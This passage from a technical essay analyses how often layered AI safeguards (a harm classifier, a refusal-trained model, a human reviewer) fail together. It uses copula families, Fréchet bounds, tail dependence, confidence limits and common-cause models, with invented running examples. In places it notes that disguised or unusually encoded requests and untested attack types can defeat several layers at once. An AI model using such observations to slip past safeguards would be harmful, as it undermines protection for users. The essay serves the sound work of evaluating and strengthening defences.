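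Knowing joint failure rates does not determine rho either. Fuchs, Schmidt and Wang, in *A note on Bertino and Fredricks–Nelsen copulas*, study pairs of variables for which C(t, t) is known at every t. If C(t, t) always equals t², two safeguards with equal failure rates fail together exactly as often as independent ones would, but rho can still be anywhere between −0.5 and about 0.288.

Ferson and colleagues found the same weakness in further experiments, where they tried to use statements such as "the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.6" to tighten bounds on the distribution of the sum of two variables. A very low sum resembles joint failure in that both variables must be low, though the two quantities differ. In the first experiment, each variable was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 4, and their ordinary correlation was zero. An optimization program searched the joint distributions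 that met these conditions for the highest and lowest probability that the sum would fall at or below each possible value. Knowing that the correlation was zero left most of the uncertainty that exists without any assumption about dependence.

They repeated the experiment with whole numbers from 1 to 25 to check that the result was not due to having so few possible values. A correlation of zero again removed little of the uncertainty overall and none in the tails. Raising the correlation to 0.5 tightened the bounds slightly overall but barely changed them in the tails.

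They say this is because many different copulas produce the same correlation, especially when it is near zero, and the bounds depend on local features of the copula that are lost in an average. A correlation is more informative the closer it is to its extreme, so 0.8 is more informative than exactly zero. They doubt that another measure of correlation would help much. They still advise analysts to include any correlation they know, partly because decision-makers find it easier to dismiss an analysis that leaves out available evidence.

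### Joint failure rates at nearby thresholds

A measurement of joint failure close to the thresholds in use is much more informative. Suppose testers set the classifier slightly more leniently, and it missed 2.5% of harmful requests. The model complied with 10%, as before, and both safeguards failed on 0.6%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the classifier missed 250, and the model complied with 60 of those. (These results are also invented.)

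The operator then tightens the classifier so that it misses only 2%, and it now catches 50 of the requests it used to miss. Anywhere from none to all of these 50 were among the 60 joint failures, so between 10 and 60 joint failures remain. J is therefore between 0.001 and 0.006. This interval is a quarter as wide as the Fréchet interval and requires no assumption about the correlation or its sign.

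The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Changing one safeguard's failure rate by some amount can change the joint failure rate by at most that amount, and tightening a threshold can never increase it. If C(a₀, b₀) = θ at the tested thresholds, then

max(0, a + b − 1, θ − (a₀ − a)⁺ − (b₀ − b)⁺) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b, θ + (a − a₀)⁺ + (b − b₀)⁺),

where x⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Nelsen proves that these are the best possible bounds when the copula is known at one point, because each of them is itself a copula with the measured value.

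The formula also shows how close the tested point has to be to the thresholds in use. The test lowers the upper bound only if θ, plus any increase in the failure rates between the tested point and the thresholds in use, is less than 0.02. It raises the lower bound only if θ is greater than the total reduction in the failure rates between the same two points. Tests in the middle of the rankings meet neither condition. *Best-possible bounds on sets of bivariate distribution functions* (Nelsen, Quesada Molina and colleagues, 2004) applies bounds of this type to distributions whose values are known at the quartiles. For the classifier and the model, the quartiles give nine combinations of thresholds, at which each safeguard fails on 25%, 50% or 75% of requests. Even if J equalled the independence product at all nine, it could still be anything from 0 to 0.02 at the thresholds in use.

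When the copula is known at several points, each point gives its own bounds, and the analyst takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Peter Tankov extended the method in 2011 to whole regions of known values. *Bounds on Capital Requirements For Bivariate Risk with Given Marginals* (Bernard, Liu and colleagues, 2013) applies it to an insurer with two lines of business. The insurer has many years of data from normal conditions but very little from catastrophes, so the paper treats the copula as known only when both losses fall within their central 90%. Within that region, it tries independence, perfect positive dependence and perfect negative dependence.

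Their method gives much tighter bounds for the running example than any plausible rank correlation. Suppose the copula is known wherever both failure rates are between 5% and 95%:

| Known dependence in the central region | Interval for J at 2% and 10% |
|---|---|
| Independence | 0 to 0.005 |
| Perfect dependence | 0.02 |
| Opposite dependence | 0 |

If the safeguards were independent in the central region, they would fail together on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of requests when the classifier missed 5%, and tightening the classifier to miss 2% cannot add joint failures. Under perfect dependence, the lowest 5% in one ranking are also the lowest 5% in the other, so everything the classifier misses at 2% falls within the lowest 10% of the model's ranking. Knowing the dependence in the central region narrows the bounds this much because the region's edge is close to the thresholds in use. If the region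 started at 25% instead of 5%, independence inside it would not narrow the Fréchet interval at all.

These bounds are always valid, but with more than one known value they may be wider than necessary. The formulas then produce a quasi-copula, a function that has the right values at the edges and changes no faster than a copula can, but may assign a negative probability to some rectangle. Tankov gave conditions under which the bounds are true copulas. Bernard and colleagues add a simpler condition that covers any rectangular region of known values, so the intervals in the table above cannot be narrowed. In *Marginal and dependence uncertainty*, Bartl, Kupper and colleagues (2017) construct a two-variable example, with a different pattern of known values, in which no joint distribution reaches the upper bound. They also show that this problem disappears if the separate failure rates and the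 known joint rates are upper limits, as they often are in test results, rather than exact values.

With three or more safeguards, the improved lower bound is usually a quasi-copula. Lux and Papapantoleon show that it is a true copula only in essentially trivial situations. In one of their examples, the joint probability of three variables is known only at the point where each separate probability is one half, and it equals the value under independence. The resulting lower bound assigns a probability of −0.025 to a small cube. An analyst who only wants J at one set of thresholds can still use the bound, because it holds at every point. If the classifier, the model and the reviewer failed together on 0.15% of requests when the classifier missed 2.5%, they fail together on at most 0.15% when it misses 2%. Negative probabilities complicate calculations that average over the whole distribution,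 such as the expected harm from all requests. Lux and Papapantoleon had to develop a substitute for the usual integral to do such calculations for option prices. They report that information about correlations or the prices of related options then narrowed their price bounds significantly.

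## How much does assuming a copula family help?

A rank correlation constrains J only weakly because many copulas share the same value. Analysts often narrow the choice by assuming a parametric family, a set of copulas that have the same formula and differ only in the value of a parameter. Kendall's tau then determines the parameter, which determines all of C and gives a single value for J = C(0.02, 0.10). A range for tau gives a range for J, usually a narrow one.

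### Five families

The formulas below come from the lists in *Beyond unidimensional poverty analysis using distributional copula models for mixed ordered-continuous outcomes* (2020) and *Total loss estimation using copula-based regression models* (2012), except the survival Clayton formula, which comes from *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market--Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026).

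| Family | C(u, v) | Parameter for a given tau | Value at tau = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φ_r(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)) | r = sin(π tau/2) | 0.707 |
| Frank | −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1)/(e^(−θ) − 1)] | tau = 1 − (4/θ)(1 − D₁(θ)) | 5.74 |
| Clayton | (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ = 2 tau/(1 − tau) | 2 |
| Survival Clayton | u + v − 1 + ((1 − u)^(−θ) + (1 − v)^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ = 2 tau/(1 − tau) | 2 |
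| Gumbel | exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)) | θ = 1/(1 − tau) | 2 |

In the Gaussian row, Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable, and Φ_r is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation r. In the Frank row, D₁(θ) is the Debye function, the average of t/(eᵗ − 1) for t between 0 and θ. The Frank equation has no closed-form solution for θ, so software solves it numerically.

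The survival Clayton copula is the Clayton copula with both rankings reversed. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures* recommends it for financial losses, where high values are dangerous. Here failure is a low score, so the ordinary Clayton copula is the equivalent choice. Analysts who borrow a family from another field need to check which end of the scale is dangerous there.

*Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) combines two machine-learned risk scores for breast cancer. It uses the Gaussian, Clayton, Gumbel and Frank families as a small standard set that covers the main patterns of dependence.

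### The running example

With a tau of 0.5, the Clayton copula gives J = 1/√(0.02⁻² + 0.10⁻² − 1) = 1/√(2,500 + 100 − 1) = 0.0196. The other families give much lower values.

| Assumption | J if tau = 0.5 | J if tau is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PQD without a family | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Survival Clayton | 0.0053 | 0.0043 to 0.0067 |
| Frank | 0.0085 | 0.0067 to 0.0106 |
| Gumbel | 0.0107 | 0.0081 to 0.0136 |
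| Gaussian | 0.0143 | 0.0113 to 0.0171 |
| Clayton | 0.0196 | 0.0185 to 0.0199 |

All five families satisfy PQD when tau is positive, so every value lies inside the PQD interval. Within one family, even a fairly loose constraint on tau narrows the interval a great deal. For example, the Frank range is about a fifth as wide as the PQD interval.

J varies nearly fourfold between families, even with tau and both separate failure rates held fixed. The model complies with 27% of the requests that the classifier misses under the survival Clayton copula, and with 98% under the Clayton copula. If a developer may deploy the system only when J is at most 0.01, they could deploy it under the survival Clayton and Frank copulas but not under the other three.

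The choice of family matters most when dependence is moderate, because all five families converge at the extremes. They approach independence as tau approaches 0, with J approaching 0.002, and perfect dependence as tau approaches 1, with J approaching 0.02.

A correlation figure can also hide a choice of copula family. Ferson and colleagues calculate the joint probability of two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and a "correlation" of 0.2. If 0.2 is the failure correlation, the joint probability is 0.101. If 0.2 is a value on the −1 to 1 scale they use for the Frank copula, it is 0.0695. The relative gap is wider for the classifier and the model, with J equal to 0.0104 on the first reading and 0.0023 on the second.

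### Tail dependence

The families differ most near the corners of the square of ranks. If both safeguards have the same failure rate t, then C(t, t)/t is the share of the first safeguard's failures in which the second also fails. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) defines lower tail dependence as the limit of this share as t approaches zero. Upper tail dependence is the corresponding limit for extremely high scores.

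The table gives the share at a tau of 0.5.

| Family | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (tau = 0) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Survival Clayton | 25% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Frank | 37% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Gumbel | 39% | 15% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 47% | 27% | 17% | 0 |
| Clayton | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Only the Clayton copula has lower tail dependence, equal to 2^(−1/θ), so however strict the two safeguards become, the second still misses about 71% of what gets past the first. The survival Clayton copula has the same tail dependence, but at the top of the rankings, among requests both safeguards easily recognise as harmful. The Gumbel copula also has tail dependence only at the top, and the Frank and Gaussian copulas have none at either end.

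Safeguards can be far from independent at the thresholds in use even when the limit is zero. With the Gaussian copula and failure rates of 0.1%, the second safeguard misses 17% of what gets past the first, about 165 times the figure under independence. This share falls to zero as the failure rates do, but too slowly to make joint failure negligible at any failure rate that a developer is likely to reach.

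The choice of family matters more when safeguards are better. The Clayton value of J is about three times the survival Clayton value when both failure rates are 10%, 24 times at 1% and more than 230 times at 0.1%. In *Impact of copulas for modeling bivariate distributions on system reliability*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2013) also found that the relative difference between copulas increased greatly as components became more reliable in engineering systems that fail only if every component fails. They conclude that the Gaussian copula, the usual choice in practice, gives only one of many possible answers and may be severely biased.

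Engineers have since found similar results for slopes and trusses. Tang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Copula-based approaches for evaluating slope reliability under incomplete probability information*, found that the calculated probability of a slope failing differed considerably between copulas. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) calculates the probability that a truss fails under several loads. When the loads have tail dependence, a Gaussian copula severely underestimates this probability, and a larger simulation does not correct the error.

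### Why data may not settle the family

An analyst could record both scores for many requests and choose the copula family that fits best. This works well when the candidate families differ across the whole unit square. *Some copula inference procedures adapted to the presence of ties* (2016) reports simulations with 150 observations and a tau of 0.5. When the data came from a Gumbel copula, a goodness-of-fit test rejected the Clayton family in every sample but the Frank family in only 64% of them.

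In the running example, the Gumbel and Frank copulas give fairly similar values of J, 0.0107 and 0.0085, so confusing them would do limited harm. At failure rates of 0.1%, however, the Gumbel value is ten times the Frank value. A test result that is good enough for one pair of thresholds could therefore be useless for a stricter pair.

Copula families are harder to tell apart when dependence is weak. In simulations with some incompletely observed values in *A non-parametric estimator for Archimedean copulas under flexible censoring scenarios* (2024), the test seldom rejected the three wrong families when the true copula was Frank with a tau of 0.2. It rejected wrong families more often as tau increased. *A goodness-of-fit test for bivariate extreme-value copulas* (2011) could not reject any of its candidate families with 1,466 observations. It treats this as a minor concern because those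 candidates, which include the Gumbel family, would make roughly the same predictions. This reasoning does not apply to families with different tails.

Tests of overall fit can miss a large error in J because they use all the requests, while J depends on very few. Suppose the true copula is the Frank copula above, with J = 0.0085. Choose requests that defeat only the classifier, making up 1.15% of all requests, and swap their model scores with those of an equal number that defeat only the model. J rises to 0.02, its highest possible value. The other 97.7% of requests keep their scores, C changes by at most 0.0115 at any pair of thresholds, and tau rises by less than 0.1. A family that described the original data well would describe most of the altered data equally well, but its prediction for J would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

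*Bayesian heterogeneous copula mixtures with nonparametric margins* (Liu, 2026) analyzes a US health survey of 5,336 adults. Grip strength and daily activity were almost uncorrelated, but low values of the two clustered strongly, while high values did not. A Gaussian copula missed this pattern in data held back from the fitting. Liu also points out that tail dependence is not a continuous function of the copula's density when all copulas are allowed, so two copulas can have different tail dependence even if they are too close for any practical sample to separate them.

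Scores from ordinary traffic can also mislead, because most ordinary requests are harmless and J concerns harmful ones. The two safeguards may rate many of the same harmless requests as suspicious, for example because both react to the same alarming words, but this pattern may not hold for disguised harmful requests that contain no such words.

### A cause that defeats both safeguards

A dependence model can also start from a mechanism that causes joint failures. Engineers have long studied common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. Ferson and colleagues list vibration, humidity, flooding and fire among the possible causes and, citing work from 1981, report that such failures often dominate random hardware failures. For a classifier and a refusal-trained model, the shared cause could be an unusual encoding of a request that neither recognizes as harmful.

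Eslamimehr includes such a model in the guardrail design *SAGE*. A shared cause occurs with probability at most γ and may defeat every layer. Without it, the layers fail independently, at rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Conditioning on whether the cause occurs gives

J ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂…

With an invented γ of 0.005, inserting 0.02 and 0.10 for the two rates gives 0.0070. But the rates in this formula apply only when the shared cause is absent, while the tested rates a and b include failures from every cause. If the shared cause always defeats both safeguards, then a = γ + (1 − γ)ε₁, and similarly for b. Solving for ε₁ and ε₂ gives

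J = γ + (a − γ)(b − γ)/(1 − γ),

which is 0.0064 in the example. Five of every 6.4 joint failures come from the shared cause.

If the shared cause also defeats the human reviewer, adding the reviewer lowers J only to 0.0053, and no number of further layers exposed to the same cause can bring it below 0.005. Eslamimehr applies this to certification. Suppose J must not exceed 0.005. If γ is 0.004, the classifier and the model exceed the limit, with J at 0.0055, but adding the reviewer reduces it to 0.0043. If γ is 0.006, no additional layer can bring J within the limit unless that layer can still work when the shared cause occurs. Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for layers with different vendors, training data and types of input.

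The shared-cause model narrows the PQD interval only if there is a limit on γ, because J rises from 0.002 to 0.02 as γ rises from 0 to 0.02. Eslamimehr treats γ as something to measure through deliberate attacks on the system and exercises that simulate changing inputs. The model also assumes that the safeguards are independent when the shared cause is absent. If some topics make both safeguards more likely to fail, without making either certain to fail, this assumption is false, and a γ that counts only the dramatic shared failures will underestimate J.

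Reliability engineers often express γ through the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses this approach. In the running example, the classifier fails on 2% of harmful requests, so a γ of 0.005 corresponds to a beta factor of 25% for the classifier.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, assumes a beta factor of at most 0.15 between layers that use methods from different fields. Applying 0.15 to the classifier's failures would give γ = 0.003 and J = 0.0047. There is little support for this value. Patil lists eight families of attack, judges that about one of them would work against any kind of detector, and rounds 1/8 up to 0.15. But that family could account for more than one in eight attacks, because attackers can choose the family that works.

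In the main text, Patil bounds the correlation between two layers' failures by the overlap between the features they examine plus a small remainder, the beta factor. The derivation in the appendix has the square root of the overlap instead. Patil expects overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 for layers from different fields. With the square root, these allow correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 before the remainder is added. In the running example, those correlations would give a J of 0.011 to 0.018, so even these small overlaps would leave room for joint failure close to the Fréchet bound.

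### Interpolating between the product and the smallest failure rate

*CivicShield* also contains a simpler formula, which Patil describes as a heuristic. It interpolates between independence and a single layer's failure rate:

J = (independence product)^(1 − ρ) × (failure rate of the worst layer)^ρ.

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1. The result depends on which layer counts as the worst. If it is the layer with the smallest failure rate, J reaches the Fréchet upper bound at ρ = 1 and never exceeds it. For two safeguards, the formula is then the Cuadras–Augé copula, (uv)^(1 − ρ) min(u, v)^ρ, so it belongs with the families above. In the running example, ρ = 0.5 gives J = 0.0063.

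"Worst layer" would more naturally mean the layer that fails most often, but the formula can then produce impossible results. For the classifier and the model, J would exceed the classifier's own failure rate of 0.02 whenever ρ exceeded 0.59. At ρ = 1, J would be 0.10, so the two safeguards together would stop fewer requests than the classifier alone.

Patil applies the formula to four layers with estimated failure rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, whose product is 0.045%. The published results match neither reading:

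| ρ | Formula with the smallest rate, 5% | Formula with the largest rate, 30% | Patil's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.18% | 0.32% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.47% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 8.2% |

The last result is above the Fréchet upper bound of 5%, so no dependence between the layers could produce it from those failure rates. This error is on the cautious side, but it makes the table unusable as a sensitivity analysis. The 5% failure rate for human reviewers is also doubtful, because Patil justifies it by their success with flagged cases, and an attack that no earlier layer flags may never reach them. Patil does warn that ρ is an estimate and that the layers' failure correlations still need measuring.

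The parameter ρ is also easy to mistake for an ordinary correlation. In the Cuadras–Augé copula, a ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of one third and, in the running example, to a failure correlation of only 0.10. Someone who measured a failure correlation of 0.5 between two layers and used it as ρ would greatly underestimate J.

### Where the precision comes from

Assuming a copula family gives planners a single estimate, which they often need, for instance to predict how many harmful answers a system will give per million requests. An interval from 0.002 to 0.02 may be too wide to choose between designs. A family also predicts J at every pair of thresholds, so an operator can estimate the effect of tightening one safeguard before doing it. Because the formula is explicit, another analyst can replace it and repeat the calculation. The predictions can also be tested, and Liu recommends doing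 so by comparing conditional tail probabilities at definite thresholds with held-out data, since they are easier to interpret than limits. The equivalent check for safeguards is to compare the predicted and observed shares of the classifier's misses that the model also lets through.

The main objection is that the narrow range for J accounts for uncertainty about tau but not about the family. If the true copula were the Clayton copula with J = 0.0196, an analyst who assumed the Frank family would get a range for J that converged to 0.0085 as they collected more data on tau.

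Repeating the calculation with several families exposes this problem, but loses most of the precision gained by assuming one family. With tau between 0.4 and 0.6, the five families cover values from 0.0043 to 0.0199, a range almost nine tenths as wide as the PQD interval. Even that range is not a bound, because other PQD copulas with the same tau reach both 0.002 and 0.02. Choosing the most cautious family doesn't help much either, because at a tau of 0.5 the Clayton value is only 2% below the Fréchet upper bound, which requires no assumption about dependence.

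Liu's alternative is to fit a weighted mixture of Clayton, Gumbel, Frank and Gaussian copulas, so that the data influence the shape of the tails. The estimates of tail dependence converge to the true values as the sample grows, provided that the true copula is itself such a mixture. Even a copula with a small weight can greatly increase joint failures. Suppose a mixture gives a weight of 90% to the Frank copula and 10% to the Clayton copula, each with the parameter from the table of formulas. If two safeguards each fail on 0.1% of harmful requests, the second would miss about 7.6% of what gets past the first, thirteen times the share under the Frank copula alone. In Liu's simulations with weak dependence, the weights needed the largest samples to estimate accurately, while the estimates of tail dependence became accurate with much smaller ones.

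## How much data does a narrower bound need?

To get a useful range for the failure correlation φ, testers have to run both safeguards on the same harmful inputs and count the inputs that defeat both. With that count, they can put an upper limit on J directly. If a and b are exactly 0.02 and 0.10, showing that φ is at most 0.2 is the same as showing that J is at most 0.0104.

### What φ adds to a direct measurement

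The extra step of measuring φ would be worthwhile if φ stayed the same when failure rates changed. A developer could then measure it once and predict J for a stricter classifier without a new test.

φ is probably not stable. Ćmiel and Ledwina (2019), in *Validation of Association*, treat φ as a function of the two thresholds and show that it cannot be constant across all pairs of thresholds unless it is zero everywhere. This is because, under the Fréchet bounds, the highest attainable φ falls towards zero as the classifier becomes much stricter and the model stays the same, so any fixed positive value eventually becomes impossible.

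φ can stay constant if both failure rates fall together. For example, a blend of 20% perfect dependence and 80% independence gives a φ of 0.2 whenever the two rates are equal. Other copulas behave differently, even with the same Kendall's tau of 0.5:

| Family | φ if both failure rates are 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Clayton | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

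A developer who measured φ at failure rates of 10% and applied it at 1% would overstate J more than fivefold under the Frank copula and slightly understate it under the Clayton copula. A larger sample at 10% would not correct either error. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a fitted dependence model is wrong in the optimistic direction, the probability that its confidence bound is valid falls to zero as the sample grows.

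### Counting joint failures

Suppose testers run n independent harmful inputs through both safeguards and find no joint failures. With a true joint failure rate of J, this happens with probability (1 − J)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any J that makes this probability less than 5%. They therefore need:

- 287 inputs to show that J is at most 0.0104
- 748 inputs to show that J is at most 0.004
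- 1,497 inputs to show that J is at most 0.002

With the human reviewer added, the three-layer independence product is 0.0004. Showing that J is no higher than this would take 7,488 inputs without a joint failure. Srivastava gives the same calculation for rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which need 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure.

Testers need to run the model only on the inputs that the classifier misses, about 15 of the 748, since the others cannot be joint failures. Most of the work is therefore collecting harmful inputs that represent the distribution of interest.

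The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to samples that contain joint failures. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of J at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 5% probability. Three joint failures in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 0.003 and an upper limit of 0.0077. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end and runs from 0.0006 to 0.0087. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, so its confidence level is at least 95% at any sample size. Bhardwaj and colleagues use it whenever they have observed the outcome of the whole system, in which case they need no assumption about dependence between components.

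Approximations can be very inaccurate with so few failures. *Detecting dependence structure* (Ćmiel and Ledwina, 2024) shows that an estimate of φ has a variance of about 1/n under independence and is roughly normal in large samples. This suggests adding 1.645/√n to the estimate to get a 95% upper limit. If 287 inputs produce no joint failures and the separate failure rates are 2% and 10%, the estimate of φ is −0.048 and the upper limit is 0.05. This would limit J to 0.0041, while the exact limit is 0.0104. The normal approximation fails because independent safeguards would produce only about 0.6 joint failures on average in 287 inputs.

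### Why the true rate is so hard to prove

If J is exactly 0.002, an attempt to show that it is at most 0.002 will almost always fail, because a valid 95% upper limit falls at or below the true value in at most 5% of tests, whatever the sample size. A developer whose safeguards are independent therefore has almost no chance of showing that J is no higher than the independence product, and needs to aim for a limit above the true rate.

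The table shows what it takes to prove that J is at most 0.004 when it is really 0.002.

| Joint failures allowed | Harmful inputs needed | Chance of success if J is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 748 | 22% |
| 2 | 1,572 | 39% |
| 5 | 2,626 | 57% |
| 12 | 4,857 | 82% |

The 748 inputs in the first row are enough only if the developer is lucky. The test needs more than six times as many for a reasonable chance of success.

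Testers must choose the sample size in advance. If they keep adding inputs and recalculating the limit until it looks good enough, the probability of a false claim rises above 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a method that allows continuous checking. To show that J is at most 0.004, testers can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.996 for every input that at least one safeguard stops, and halve it for every joint failure. They can make the claim when the score reaches 20, and the probability of ever making it wrongly is at most 5%. Without joint failures this takes 1,494 inputs, and each joint failure adds about 346. If J is 0.002, the average is about 4,900 inputs.

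### Uncertain failure rates

The calculation of J from φ also needs a and b, which are themselves estimates. Suppose tests put a at no more than 0.03, b at no more than 0.12 and φ between 0 and 0.2. Since J rises with all three when φ is positive and the failure rates are below 50%, the highest possible J comes from inserting the three upper limits:

J ≤ 0.03 × 0.12 + 0.2 × √(0.03 × 0.97 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.0147.

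This is about 40% above the 0.0104 that the point estimates of a and b would give.

The limit on J also has a lower confidence level than the three limits used to compute it. If each of the three has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%, so the limit on J has a confidence level of only 85%. To reach 95%, each of the three needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. This correction, the Bonferroni rule, does not require the three estimates to be independent, which matters because they usually come from the same inputs. For a test without failures, going from 95% to 98.3% increases the required sample by about 37%.

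Under this rule, measuring more quantities can loosen a bound, because every quantity then needs a stricter confidence level. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by fixing the largest set of quantities in advance and dividing the permitted error among all of them, even if a calculation uses only some. In their four-stage system with 717 test runs, this lowered the guaranteed success rate from 0.2455 to 0.2357 for a calculation that used ten of the fourteen quantities. Measuring J directly avoids the problem because it needs only one interval.

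### Failing to find dependence

A conventional test of independence measures the evidence against the assumption that φ is zero. With 287 inputs and known failure rates of 2% and 10%, a test at the 5% level would reject independence only if there were three or more joint failures. If φ were 0.05, J would be about twice the independence product, but the test would reject independence only about 12% of the time. A report that "no significant dependence was found" may therefore mean only that the sample was small.

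An equivalence test starts by assuming that the dependence is at least as large as some margin, rather than zero, and the data must provide evidence against that assumption. The usual procedure sets a margin on each side of zero and runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when a 90% confidence interval for φ lies entirely between the margins. The conclusion is only that any dependence is smaller than the margin, because no finite sample can establish that φ is exactly zero.

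In the running example, φ cannot be lower than −0.048, so a lower margin of −0.05 holds automatically. Only the upper margin needs testing, by showing that J is below the corresponding limit. A margin of 0.05 corresponds to a J of 0.0041, so it needs nearly as many inputs as the last row of the table above. A margin of 0.2 needs far fewer. If the safeguards are independent, a test with 604 inputs that allows up to two joint failures has an 88% chance of success.

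The developer should set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm it can tolerate. Srivastava requires this for any claim about a rate, and classifies the claim as unresolved rather than safe if the upper limit is above the threshold.

### Tests of positive quadrant dependence

Tests of PQD raise the same issue about the burden of proof. *Nonparametric Tests for Positive Quadrant Dependence* (Denuit and Scaillet, 2001 working paper; revised version published 2004) develops one test for each way of assigning that burden. Both tests calculate how far the observed joint probability exceeds the product of the separate probabilities at each pair of thresholds on a grid.

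Their first test assumes PQD and rejects it if the shortfalls are too large to attribute to chance. Rejection is evidence that PQD fails somewhere, but failing to reject shows only that the data are compatible with PQD. The second test assumes that PQD fails at some point on the grid, and rejects this assumption only if the excess is significantly positive at every grid point. Rejecting it supports PQD at the grid points but not between them.

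Denuit and Scaillet applied both tests to 1,466 American insurance claims, comparing the size of each loss with the cost of settling it. The two were clearly positively correlated, with a Spearman's rho of 0.44. The first test did not reject PQD, but the second could not establish it, either across the deciles or among the largest claims, because the excess was close to zero at many grid points. At the 5% level, the second test requires a t-statistic above 1.645 at every point, but the smallest was 0.95 across the deciles and 0.70 among the largest claims.

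Scaillet (2005) extended the approach in *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov type test for positive quadrant dependence*, using a statistic based on the largest shortfall anywhere on the square of ranks. Gijbels, Omelka and Sznajder (2010) object in *Positive quadrant dependence tests for copulas* that Scaillet's resampling methods do not generate data that satisfy PQD, although the test depends on how its statistic behaves when PQD is true. They simulate independent scores instead, since independence is the borderline case of PQD.

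Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Positive Quadrant Dependence* that failing to reject PQD does not distinguish independence from strictly positive dependence. In their own test, they assume PQD and look for evidence against independence, so a significant result cannot justify PQD itself. In their simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version was the least powerful overall of the six tests they compared.

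All of these tests are weak in the corner that determines J. At failure rates of 2% and 10%, the largest possible shortfall is the independence product itself, 0.002. At the medians, the sampling error in a sample of 1,466 has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so a statistic based on the largest shortfall could overlook two safeguards that never fail together. Gijbels and colleagues also study a statistic that gives more weight to the edges of the square, where they say crucial differences between copulas often lie. Weighting does not add observations, however, and even a test at just this one pair of thresholds would need 1,497 inputs without a joint failure to show that J is below 0.002.

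To lower the upper bound, a developer needs negative dependence rather than PQD, and proving it takes many inputs at these rates. If J were really 0.001, the developer would need about 9,700 inputs to have an 82% chance of showing that it is at most 0.002.

### When the test inputs are not what they seem

The sample sizes above assume that test inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, with correct labels. Test sets for AI safeguards often contain many variants of the same attack, which tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,500 prompts consist of 100 attack templates with 15 versions each, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.5. Survey statisticians would divide the sample size by a design effect of 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, which leaves the equivalent of about 188 independent prompts. If there are no joint failures, the upper limit on J is about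 0.016 instead of 0.002. The evaluator would also have no joint failures from which to estimate the strength of the clustering.

Bhardwaj and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to clustering by assuming a design effect 1.31 times the largest they had measured. This changed their guaranteed success rate by at most 2.69 percentage points. A change of that size may be tolerable for a system with a success rate of around 40%, but the Fréchet interval for J in the running example is only 2 percentage points wide.

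Labelling errors can bias J in either direction. If 0.5% of the test inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless, both safeguards may correctly let them through, and the testers will count them as joint failures. Two independent safeguards would then appear to have a J of 0.007 and a φ of 0.09. If the graders instead miss 30% of the real joint failures, an apparent upper bound on J of 0.004 from a test of 748 inputs should be 0.0057. A subtler error occurs when the developers of a test set use an automated filter to decide which requests are harmful. The filter may discard disguised requests that would have defeated both safeguards, and later counts will not include them.

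Even a perfect test supports claims only about inputs like those tested. Suppose it shows that J is at most 0.004, but 1% of harmful requests in deployment are of a type the test did not include. If all of these defeat both safeguards, J could be as high as 0.014. Attackers who look for weaknesses deliberately shift their requests away from the types tested.

Changes to the safeguards can have the same effect. An update to the model may leave its overall compliance rate at 10% but shift its failures to the requests that the classifier misses. Srivastava proposes that every piece of evidence list the components it depends on, so that a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence and a smaller change triggers a review or a retest.

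## When does theory give a reason to expect a sign?

Proving the sign of a dependence from test results can take thousands of harmful inputs. A theory of why safeguards fail together might supply the sign with less testing. Software engineers developed such a theory in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system combines the programs' outputs. Supporters hoped that programs written independently would fail independently, so that engineers could multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together.

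### One difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work does not have this effect. They imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Two teams that have no contact make two independent draws, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

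J = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

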